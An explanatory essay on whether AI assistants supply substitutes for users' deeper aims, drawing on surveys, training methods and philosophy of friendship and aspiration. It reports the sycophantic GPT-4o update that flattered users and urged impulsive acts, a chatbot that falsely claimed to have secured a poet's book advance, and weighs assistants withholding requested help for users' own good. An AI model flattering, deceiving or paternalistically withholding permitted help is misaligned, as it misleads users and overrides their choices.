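# When AI assistants supply a substitute for what people ultimately want

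## The worry and the argument behind it

An AI assistant is a program that converses in ordinary language and can provide explanations, drafts, advice or just conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants, while Replika and Character.AI sell similar technology as a companion. People often ask an assistant for one thing as a means to something else they want, and some researchers worry that getting the first can make them want the second less.

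Two imaginary users illustrate the worry. Ana wants to understand a difficult book. After reading forty pages and following perhaps half of them, she asks an assistant for a summary, which is accurate and takes five minutes to read. Her curiosity satisfied, she puts the book back on the shelf. Ben has moved to a city where he knows nobody, and he wants friends. Each evening he talks to a chatbot that answers at once and asks about his day, and he goes to bed feeling less alone. On the evening he had meant to try a climbing club, he stays in. Both got what they asked for, but after a year of this Ana may no longer care much about understanding hard books, and Ben may find other people more trouble than they are worth.

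Neither story has to go that way. Ana could use the summary as a guide and get further into the book than she would have alone. Ben could rehearse an awkward introduction with the chatbot and then go to the club. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) collected comments from British undergraduates that point in both directions. One student wrote that AI "has made me less likely to do independent research", while another was glad that it saved research time "so I can enjoy time with friends more". The first comment makes the assistant look like a substitute, which quiets a want without achieving what the want was for, and the second makes it look like a complement, which helps a person pursue what they ultimately want.

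### How developers train an assistant on ratings

An AI assistant's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to answer people usefully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and a set of reward signals scores them. The developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Some of this information comes from people who compare replies side by side, or from users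 who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Suppose the model has written Ana two replies, a clean summary and a shorter one that ends by suggesting which chapter she should read first and what to look for in it. A rater with a minute to spare may well prefer the clean summary, and so may Ana. But they rate the reply long before anybody could know whether she understood the book, so a rating of that one reply can carry no direct information about her understanding. Likewise, Ben's thumbs-up at eleven at night carries no direct information about whether he will have friends by spring.

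Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, treat this as a general fault in current training. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and by "myopia" they mean a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment. They point out that even methods that train a model on written principles mostly assess isolated replies. They review other people's findings and report no new experiment, and they say that training is only one of several causes of the harms they fear. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describe the same mismatch. Developers typically train models to win approval in brief, separate exchanges, but people then use them over long periods.

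OpenAI ran into a version of the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, affirming users' views whether or not the views deserved it. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. The company conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It thought several changes had combined to cause the trouble, with user feedback probably amplifying it. The episode is good evidence that approval can pull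 a model towards pleasing people, but not, by itself, that anyone came to want friends or knowledge less.

### Requests and aims

A request is what a person asks the assistant for at a given moment, and an aim is what the person wants that request to help them achieve. Ana requests a summary, and her aim is to understand the book. Ben requests conversation tonight, and his aim is to have friends.

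The wording of a request seldom settles which aim lies behind it. An editor who must decide by noon whether to commission a review could send exactly Ana's message, and the summary would be all the editor needed. One aim can also serve another: Ana might want to understand the book so that she can hold her own in a reading group. People are not always clear about their own aims, and some aims are aspirations, where a person is still trying to appreciate the value of what they seek.

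At least one developer has written the distinction into its instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, separates a user's "immediate desires" from the user's "final goals". For example, somebody who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The document also discusses reliance, in cases close to Ana's and Ben's. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and that reliance is fine because the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources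 of support. The document also tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. These are Anthropic's intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them.

### How many people use assistants this way

Many students do what Ana does. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025. Of these, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, about four in ten had used them to summarise articles, books or videos, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. The most common uses were having a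 concept explained (61%) and getting a summary of a relevant article (49%).

Counting people like Ben is harder because estimates depend heavily on the survey question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and roughly a quarter did so daily, but only one in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In a poll from Elon University, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the figure was 27% of American adults, but this included a wide range of social and personal uses, such as amusement and role-play. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of a sample of 2,028 British adults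 had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4% did so daily, which is closer to Ben's habit. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT for this, so the issue extends well beyond companion apps.

Ben is also unusual in having no friends. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in which 33% had an AI companion and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both shares refer to the whole sample, at least 26% had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. For most of those with a companion, the fear would have to be more about friendships they already have than about friendships they never make.

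Public opinion leans towards the worry. In a June 2026 survey reported in Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help. When Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed students about their own experience, 21% said AI made them feel less lonely, 20% said it made them feel more lonely, and the rest noticed no effect. These figures can't establish whether chatbots affect loneliness.

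### The argument in five premises

The worry becomes easier to examine as an argument with separate steps:

1. The assistant meets the want but not the aim.
2. Repeated use changes what the person wants or will make an effort for.
3. That change is a loss by a standard the person has reason to accept.
4. The assistant can tell well enough when this is happening.
5. The assistant may act on that without wronging the person.

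Conclusion: an assistant should sometimes give the aim more weight than the request.

The conclusion includes the word "sometimes", so it can be true even if summaries aren't bad for readers in general and chatbots aren't bad for lonely people in general. But all five premises must hold in the same cases. Evidence that chatbots change what Ben wants, combined with evidence that an assistant can recognise Ana's situation, would not support acting in either case.

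Testing premise 1 requires two measurements, while most studies of satisfaction use only one. A researcher would ask Ana how pleased she was with the summary, then test her understanding of the book some weeks later, without an assistant. For Ben, the researcher would measure his mood after the conversation and the state of his friendships some months later. If the premise is right, the first measurement will be high and the second will show no gain.

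Premise 2 is a causal claim about change over time, and surveys are poorly suited to testing it because lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place. Testing it requires experiments that randomly assign people to use an assistant for weeks and compare them with people who use something else or nothing. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with one of three differently behaved chatbots over three weeks or go without, and asked them each week whom they would turn to for advice. Kirk and colleagues had their British participants talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks and compared them with 1,506 others who talked to it only once. Both trials lasted only weeks, whereas people make and lose friends over years. It is also hard to tell a change in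 tastes from a response to convenience. If Ana stops reading hard books because summaries are quick and free, she may like those books as much as before. To find out, one would have to take the summaries away and see whether she goes back to the books.

Experiments can supply some of the facts behind premise 3, but they can't establish it. Suppose that five years from now Ana has no interest in difficult books and is perfectly content. She may have lost something, or she may have dropped the aim for a good reason, as people often do, such as discovering that the subject bores her. The premise needs an account of when a changed preference counts as erosion, meaning a lasting weakening of the aim caused by using the substitute rather than by learning something true about the aim. It also needs a reason to give Ana's earlier view any authority over her later one. The phrase "a standard the person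 has reason to accept" is meant to exclude the private tastes of whoever designs the assistant. One such standard might be what Ana would endorse on reflection.

In premise 4, "can tell" means only that the assistant's judgement about a user is right often enough to act on. We can test this by recording those judgements and checking them against what later happens to the users. How accurate the assistant must be depends partly on how rare the problem is. Imagine that 1,000 people ask for a summary and 50 of them are in Ana's position. An assistant that correctly flags 80% of those 50, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, will flag 135 people, only 40 of them correctly. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly accurate assistant could still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The assistant can't just ask users and treat their answers as final, because they may be unsure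 themselves. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one participant found it hard to know whether the companion had given the right answer or just the welcome one. Thumbs and star ratings are also limited evidence of what people ultimately want.

Premise 5 is an ethical claim, and whether it holds depends largely on what "act" covers. The assistant could give Ana her summary and mention that the second chapter is the one worth reading in full. It could ask whether she plans to go on with the book. It could also withhold the summary until she has tried a chapter herself, which is much harder to defend unless she has asked for that. Steering or overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and anyone defending the premise has to say which of these acts are paternalistic and whether any of those are still acceptable. Evidence about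 how users react would help, but it isn't enough to establish what an assistant owes them. It also matters who is steering. A student knows that a teacher may withhold an answer and has usually agreed to it, whereas the assistant's manner is shaped by a company with its own interest in how often Ben returns. Denton and colleagues, who want training to take account of the long term, accept that what people prefer now may conflict with what is good for them, and that standards of well-being differ between cultures. They ask developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values.

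## What makes something a substitute

A substitute quiets a person's want without achieving their aim. Ana's summary is a substitute if she had been reading the book out of curiosity, the summary ended that curiosity, and she still does not understand the book. If the summary had left her as curious as before, it would only have been unhelpful.

The definition assumes that what stops a want can differ from what the want was for, and philosophers have disputed that. *Ludwig's Punch And Bertie's Comeback* (2020) recounts that Bertrand Russell thought a desire begins as a discomfort that sets off some behaviour, and that what a person desires is whatever ends that behaviour. On that view, Ana wanted a summary all along. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and somebody punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, Russell would have to say that he had wanted the punch.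 The objection is hard to answer, but Russell had noticed that people often find out what they wanted by seeing what makes the wanting stop, which is one reason they can find it hard to recognize a substitute.

The punch technically meets the definition of a substitute. Including it does little harm, because the substitutes that matter here are pleasant enough that people return to them, and people don't return for another punch. A substitute makes the want subside without changing the reasons for the aim, so a change of mind doesn't count as one. If Ana learns from the summary that the author invented the data, for example, she has a good reason to lose interest.

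The table compares a substitute with four things that resemble it.

| | Does it achieve the aim? | What happens to the want? | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | No | It goes quiet | She reads the summary and shelves the book |
| Means | It gets her part of the way | It lasts until she gets there | She looks up a term that chapter three depends on |
| Another full route | Yes | It goes quiet because she has what she wanted | A friend who knows the book takes her through every argument in it |
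| Complement | Not by itself | It grows, or gets her further | The summary shows her where the argument is heading, and she reads on |
| Poor first step | No | It stays | The summary confuses her, and she goes back to the book annoyed |

On the day Ana gets the summary, a poor first step looks just like a substitute, because either way she doesn't understand the book. We can tell which it was by whether she picks the book up again on Saturday.

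Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, gives a real example of another full route. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, had ChatGPT write practice problems and solutions in a format her screen reader could handle. She still learned the maths herself, and the accessible material let her succeed in required maths and science courses.

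### Aims that need a result and aims that need the doing

Some aims need only a result. If Ana wants her tax form filled in and an assistant fills it in correctly, she has everything she wanted. Other aims consist partly of something the person does, or of a relationship the person is in. If Ana wants to write a poem, an assistant can't do that for her, however good its poem is. If Ben wants a friendship, no one can conduct it on his behalf.

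Understanding an argument is partly being able to work through it, to say why one step follows from another and where it might fail. Ana has to have that ability herself, so her understanding is not a mere result, even though it is a state she ends up in. A pill that gave her the ability would be another full route to understanding, but a five-minute summary of a difficult book does not give it to her.

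Boyd makes much the same distinction by asking whether we care only about the outcome of an action or also about how we reach it. Boyd compares AI to an e-bike, which can take a rider farther or let the rider coast. A rider who wants to get fit loses something by coasting, while one who only wants to get to work does not.

People disagree about which aims matter in themselves and which matter only for what they bring, and a person can change their mind about an aim on reflection. Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes growing up believing that making a discovery was itself one way for a life to go well. If so, an AI that makes the discovery first takes away something people cannot replace. Lederman now thinks that what matters is what a discovery brings, such as joy, understanding or the solution to a problem. If we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands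 of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse. Lederman still counts service to others as good in itself.

The difference matters because good help can act as a substitute only when the aim requires people to do the thing themselves. If Ana's aim needs only the result, she achieves it when an assistant does what she asked and does it well. Distraction aside, she can lose interest in the form too early only if she mistakenly thinks it has gone in, and a letter from the tax office will soon revive her interest. With the book, she can have an excellent summary, know perfectly well that she hasn't read the book, and feel no urge to read it, and no letter will come to remind her.

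### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) quotes the passage, in which users float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. In Nozick's 1989 version, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the choice is for life, and users forget having made it, so no doubts spoil the pleasure. Everybody else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

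Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into his experience machine, even though it could give them the whole feeling of having made a friend. The argument is roughly that the best explanation for their refusal is that they want to have a friend, and not just to feel as though they had one. If so, a person can feel entirely satisfied without having got what they wanted.

Philosophers have mostly used the thought experiment to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. This argument takes a further step, from what people want to what is good for them. Premise 1 does not depend on that step, but it does depend on the refusals reflecting what people want.

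When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in a 2020 poll of philosophers, 13% would enter and 77% would not. But some people refuse for reasons that Nozick had asked them to set aside. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and some said they had responsibilities to other people.

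Others may prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. To test this, Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those given no details about their real lives wanted to return to reality. The share was 13% among those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, more of them should have chosen to leave.

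Rowland replies that De Brigard only reversed the direction of the bias, because the machine was now the status quo. Wanting to keep one's present life may not be a bias. *Experience machine experiments* takes up Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which seems sensible.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking 82 people about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed himself far more there. A slight majority, 54.5%, thought Boris should choose the machine. But somebody can value reality and still think a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

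The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had addressed this objection in a footnote, noting that participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That is a fair answer, but a hedonist can also object that anybody with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the real life when doing so means giving up nothing.

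De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that biases may explain the refusals, and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The other residents of Second Life are real people, though, which weakens the example.

Unlike someone in the tank, Ben also keeps the rest of his life and knows what he is talking to. In Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), the share of people choosing pleasure was 29% when the option was the machine and 53% when it was a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Ben's evenings with the chatbot are closer to the pill, so many people who would refuse the tank might accept them.

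The surveys do not establish how much people value reality, though they suggest that people differ. Whatever people value, feeling satisfied is still different from getting what one wanted. Even if hedonism is true, a man in the tank who wanted friends has none. Hedonists can say that he is no worse off for it, but that is a dispute about premise 3.

### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, on almost every philosophical account, friends care about each other for the other's sake. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, argues that neither side of a relationship with a chatbot meets this condition. The chatbot can comfort its user, but it does not care about them because it has no consciousness, emotions or deep values. The user can be fond of the chatbot and look after it, as people look after a car or a record collection,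 but they cannot care for it for its own sake because it has no interests of its own.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) focus on Ben's side in *With Friends Like These*. They argue that a chatbot is like a car rather than a camel. Things can go well or badly for both, but what counts as good for a car depends on what people want cars for, while a camel eats, drinks and breathes to keep itself going, whatever anyone wants from it.

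One might answer that users befriend the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply that companies design the character for a purpose too. They imagine Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion, and which would be broken if it cheered up.

All of this assumes that present chatbots have no interests of their own. When a reader asked why having desires would not be enough to give a chatbot interests, Helton replied that desires probably require experiences, such as pleasure and pain, that no chatbot has. Anyone who doubts that can resist the argument.

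In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) argue that friendship does not require feelings. People with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel love for families they value deeply, and it would be wrong to conclude that they cannot be friends. Weijers and Munn hold that friendship requires only that each party wishes the other well and that both find their interactions rewarding on the whole. They think some Replika users already have this kind of friendship with the program, since its goals include benefiting the user and the user's good ratings can count as its rewards.

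The disorder is a good counterexample to the idea that friends must have warm feelings. We can learn less from it about chatbots, because someone with the disorder can still value their family for its own sake. Weijers and Munn also deny that a con artist who spends months in pleasant conversation with a victim is a friend, because the con artist cares too little about the victim's welfare. By that standard, an AI companion would not count as a friend if its developers had trained it to keep people talking whether or not it did them good.

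The philosopher Valerie Tiberius takes a position in between. According to *Artificially yours*, Open Forum's review of her book, she values friendship for its enjoyment, for how friends shape our characters, and for its own sake. She accepts that chatbots can give pleasure and might help with character, but holds that real friendship involves mutual concern. A chatbot could then provide part of what a person wants from friends and substitute for the rest.

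Even if no chatbot can be a friend, some users may not be looking for a friend. Researchers also use a weaker notion, "machine companionship", which *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes as a connection that unfolds over time, is "subjectively positive" and is valued for its own sake. It does not require the machine to care. One member of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." If a person wants only comfort, a chatbot that comforts them gives them what they want and is not a substitute for anything.

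In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton argues that some relationships with chatbots are bad in one respect even when they do more good than harm. People may know that a chatbot does not care about them and still experience the relationship as one of mutual care. They are then trying to exercise their capacity for friendship on something that cannot be a friend. The philosopher Luke Roelofs objected, in a comment, that a person who knowingly uses a chatbot for relief is more like somebody who chooses to tie their own legs together and so cannot walk.

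Roelofs seems right that such a person has got what they wanted. But Helton's observation helps explain how a chatbot could ease Ben's desire for friends without deceiving him. He doesn't have to believe the chatbot cares about him, as long as he feels as if it does when he spends the evening with it.

It is not always clear which of these descriptions fits. Boyd recounts a published conversation between Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66, and her son about her "boyfriend" Max, a ChatGPT character. She likes not having to pick up Max's socks, and she says a chatbot is perfect for lonely people her age, for whom dating does not work. Max is a substitute for a human partner if she still wants one and has given up on finding one, but not if she no longer wants one. Even as a substitute, Max may be the best thing available to her.

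### Some hard cases

An audiobook lets someone understand a book as fully as reading it would, since the listener gets every sentence in order. For someone trying to get better at reading, though, it would be a substitute. A translation is enough for a reader who wants to follow the plot of a Russian novel, but not for one who is reading it to learn Russian. Translated poetry is a harder case, because part of what the reader wanted may be the sound of the original. A calculator is enough for splitting a restaurant bill. It is a complement for an engineer, but for a child learning long division it may do exactly the part the child needed to practise.

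A pet shows why the aim has to be specific. Lott and Hasselberger think that people can be friends with animals, because an animal has a good of its own, so on their view a dog could be Ben's friend. But if Ben wants people to talk to and the dog makes him content to stay at home, the dog is a substitute for them. The dog might equally get him talking to other dog owners in the park.

Whether something is a substitute sometimes depends on what happens next. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of a book to decide whether to read it. That aim needs only a result, and a good summary achieves it. But if she finishes the summary, agrees that the book sounds excellent, and no longer feels like reading it, the summary has become a substitute, because she lost interest without learning anything that counted against the book.

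Or suppose Ben has to tell his sister that he won't be home for Christmas, and he rehearses with a chatbot. Helton exempts this kind of practice from the criticism, and some developers build chatbots for it, such as Stanford's Noora, which Boyd mentions and which helps autistic people practise responding to others. The rehearsal is a complement if Ben then rings his sister with a better idea of what to say, and a substitute if it relieves him so much that he puts off the call. It could also be poor practice, because his sister may take the news less well than the chatbot did. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style*, Tiberius warns that a flattering chatbot that people can switch off at will does not prepare them for friendship with other people.

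### What premise 1 needs

Premise 1 is true of Ana only if she wants to understand the book, not just know roughly what is in it, and the summary falls short of giving her that understanding. Both are easy to believe of someone who has worked through forty hard pages. It is less certain that the summary made her stop reading. She may have been about to give up anyway, and her pleasure in the summary doesn't settle it, since she could have been pleased and still read on. We would need to know whether she would have gone back to the book without the summary.

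Ben had meant to try a climbing club, so the friends he wants are presumably people he can meet. A chatbot is not one of those, even if Weijers and Munn are right that it can be a friend. It was a substitute for such friends only if the conversation took away the loneliness that would otherwise have sent him out. If he stayed in because he was tired or shy, the chatbot gave him some company on an evening he would have spent at home anyway.

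## What an aspiration is

Ana has understood difficult books before, so she has a fair idea of what she would gain by finishing this one. Someone who wants to love classical music but still finds most of it dull has a much vaguer idea of what they would gain. They believe something in it is worth loving but can't yet hear what. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the work of coming to love the music "aspiration", and in her book *Aspiration* (2018) she tries to explain how it can be rational.

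It is puzzling how anyone could have a reason to start trying to care about something new. In a 2018 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)*, Callard said that a person who signs up for a music appreciation class presumably doesn't see the value of music yet, or they wouldn't need the class. But then it is hard to say why they should go.

Her answer is that people act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Such a reason has two sides. One concerns the person the student hopes to become. If you asked her why she was taking the class, she might say that classical music is one of the great goods of our civilisation, but this would sound a little hollow and she couldn't add much to it. The other side is whatever already appeals to her, which may be more embarrassing. For example, people she admires might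 be taking the class, or she might fantasise about a richer life with classical music in it.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls two students in Callard's book Jane and Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would take one without coming to understand music, while Jane would turn down any route to the grade that didn't also help her appreciate music. Only Jane is an aspirant, though she may not look like one. She doesn't yet love music, so she has to force herself through symphonies and promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer.

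Jane learns what music is worth by listening to it. Suppose in the sixth week she notices a theme return in a different key, and she is pleased before she remembers the chocolate. She now has a slightly better reason to listen to the next piece and a slightly clearer idea of what she is after. Callard expects her to make plenty of mistakes, because aspirants imitate other people and don't really know what they are doing, but she doesn't think there is any other way to learn.

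### Ambition, wanting to want, and transformation

Ambitious people want more of something they already value. A student who goes to medical school for a stable career is ambitious in this sense, even if she ends up caring about medicine for its own sake. Callard once thought that people could aspire to anything they could value, good or bad. She tried to write about an aspiring gangster, but found that every version of the story worked equally well for an ambitious one. She concluded that we count people as aspiring only if we think what they are moving towards is good.

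Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, suspects that Callard moralises aspiration too much by restricting it to good aims. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. It is easy to imagine the band working hard at this, but difficult to say what would be good about it. The worry about substitutes doesn't need Callard's restriction, because a person can lose a half-understood aim whether or not it was good. Premise 3 covers whether that loss matters.

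Aspiration also resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, someone wants to want to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and wishes to act on the desire to abstain. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain Frankfurt's view that the addict's will is not free because it is not the will the addict wants to have.

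Jane has a second-order desire too, since she wants to want to listen. But the addict can know what abstaining is and why it would be better, and still lack the strength to do it. Jane's understanding is also incomplete. And people can have second-order desires without aspiring to anything. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug in order to understand patients better, but doesn't want to take it or to see anything good in it.

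L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience comes closer to Callard's subject. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from being told that it smells like dead rats. A transformative experience also changes what a person cares about most. Paul's main example is having a child. She asks how anyone could rationally choose to have one when they can't know beforehand what it will be like or what they will want afterwards.

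Some philosophers reply that people can know quite a lot beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* mentions Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that someone with that background may have been transformed earlier.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that people make a single choice to be changed and that the change then unfolds by itself. Prospective parents spend time with other people's children and imagine having their own, and as Thomason explains, the moment they go ahead comes in the middle of a longer process. People can also be transformed without trying to change, as when someone they love dies.

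Close relationships usually develop gradually too. Coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but after twenty years the two people may have changed each other profoundly. If Ben skips the climbing club to spend an evening with his chatbot, he loses one small step toward such a relationship, and he would find it hard to notice the loss that night.

### Why an aspiration is easy to lose

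A music lover who has to go a month without music knows what she is missing and keeps wanting it. Jane mostly has to judge her progress by things that already appeal to her, such as having something to say to the people she admires. Suppose she asks an assistant why Beethoven's late quartets matter, and it writes her a clear, accurate page. She can now talk about them at dinner, and she feels some of the satisfaction she had imagined. By any test she knows how to apply, the page has helped her more than sitting through the quartets did. She still lacks the pleasure of hearing them, but she doesn't miss it because she has hardly felt it yet.

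Jane's listening also depends on inducements, namely the grade and the company of people she admires. If she could get these more easily in some other way, she might have little reason to keep listening. Someone who loved music would keep listening without them.

Ben's wish for friends could also be an aspiration. Suppose he has never had a close friend and pictures friendship as somebody listening to him every evening. The chatbot fits that picture exactly. Someone who has had close friends would know that friendship also involves listening to them and sometimes being needed at inconvenient times, so they would be more likely to notice how the chatbot differs from a friend.

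Aspirants do have some protection. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard describes the aspirant as aware that her appreciation is defective and feeling a need to improve it. So the page on Beethoven will stop Jane only if it also weakens that awareness. But her awareness may not be very reliable. Thomason points out that somebody trying to like yoga can find it hard to tell whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself that she does, and Jane could make the same mistake about Beethoven.

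People wanted shortcuts of this sort long before chatbots. In *Against Advice*, Callard distinguishes instructions, which help you get something you already value, from coaching, which makes you better at valuing. Young writers who ask Margaret Atwood for tips want what a coach could give them, but in the form of instructions. Atwood tells them to write every day, and admits that she doesn't do so herself. Callard thinks such advice is almost empty, because helping someone become a writer requires knowing that person's strengths and weaknesses.

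An assistant can supply endless, fluent advice of this kind, and users can easily mistake receiving it for progress. But Callard's complaint is about advice from strangers, and an assistant that had read a user's drafts for a year would be less of a stranger than Atwood. Callard also allows that people can learn from a writer they have never met, and an image from Atwood's novel *Cat's Eye* has stayed with her for almost thirty years. So the page on Beethoven could send Jane back to the quartets with something to listen for.

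### Which self an adviser should serve

If an assistant knew about someone's aspiration, it might help them keep it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, imagines a personal AI adviser that builds one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to be. It then gives the advice that seems most likely to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a user has told his adviser that he wants to be a vegetarian. When a generous host offers him meat, he asks the adviser what to do. The adviser reminds him of this hope, and he replies that he doesn't hold that value.

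Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, he may have changed his mind, or he may still hold the value and be denying it because he wants the meat. An adviser that always accepts his latest account of himself (Lang's "chasing the horizon") will go along with any excuse, while one that holds him to what he first said ("dropping anchor") will treat a real change of mind as a lapse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

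Lang proposes that the adviser reason the matter through with the user. It would ask whether he used to believe in vegetarianism, why it no longer seems right, and whether he had ever lived up to aims that he found too demanding at first. It would expect a fuller explanation of a large and sudden change than of a small one. If he felt he had betrayed himself, that would suggest weakness of will, and if his old value now seemed foreign to him, he had probably changed. When the answers settled nothing, the adviser would leave its models unchanged and wait. It could challenge him but not overrule him. Lang follows Callard in thinking that nobody can do an aspirant's work for her, just as no mentor can implant a love of music.

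This design is only a proposal, and the signs it relies on can mislead. Lang gives the counterexample of Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery but is right to help him. The design also works best when the user says something revealing. The vegetarian says that he has dropped the value, so the adviser can ask why. After reading her page on Beethoven, Jane would probably just stop mentioning music, and the adviser would have to infer from her silence that something had changed.

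### Plans that come too early

Lang's vegetarian had at least formed an aspiration, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about people who are still working out what to aspire to. Ji says an aspiration starts from a mixture of attraction, anxiety, imitation and social pressure, and takes shape as the person tries things, is disappointed by some of them, and thinks again. An AI system can turn the same vague beginnings into a plan straight away, which Ji calls "algorithmic compression". The plan makes a future look coherent and self-chosen before the person has had a chance to find out what living it would mean.

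"Opting" is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a choice that will change you, that you can't easily undo, and that leaves you aware of the life you gave up. According to Ji, the illusion is that people seem to be opting when they have only accepted an option that a system presented to them. One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to.

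In Ji's other example, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time showed them to a chatbot, which praised them for months and then claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance. It told him where to meet an agent and sign the contract, but no agent came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

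The chatbot's inventions explain most of the harm in this story, and deceiving a poet whose aims were settled would have been just as wrong. The student is a better test of Ji's argument, though parents and careers advisers also hand out ready-made plans. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but thinks AI settles the question faster. That is plausible, but Ji offers no measurements. One could give some students a finished plan and others a list of things to try, then see which group explored more over the following year. Since Callard's aspirants learn by imitation, a plan might even help students who treated it as a first attempt.

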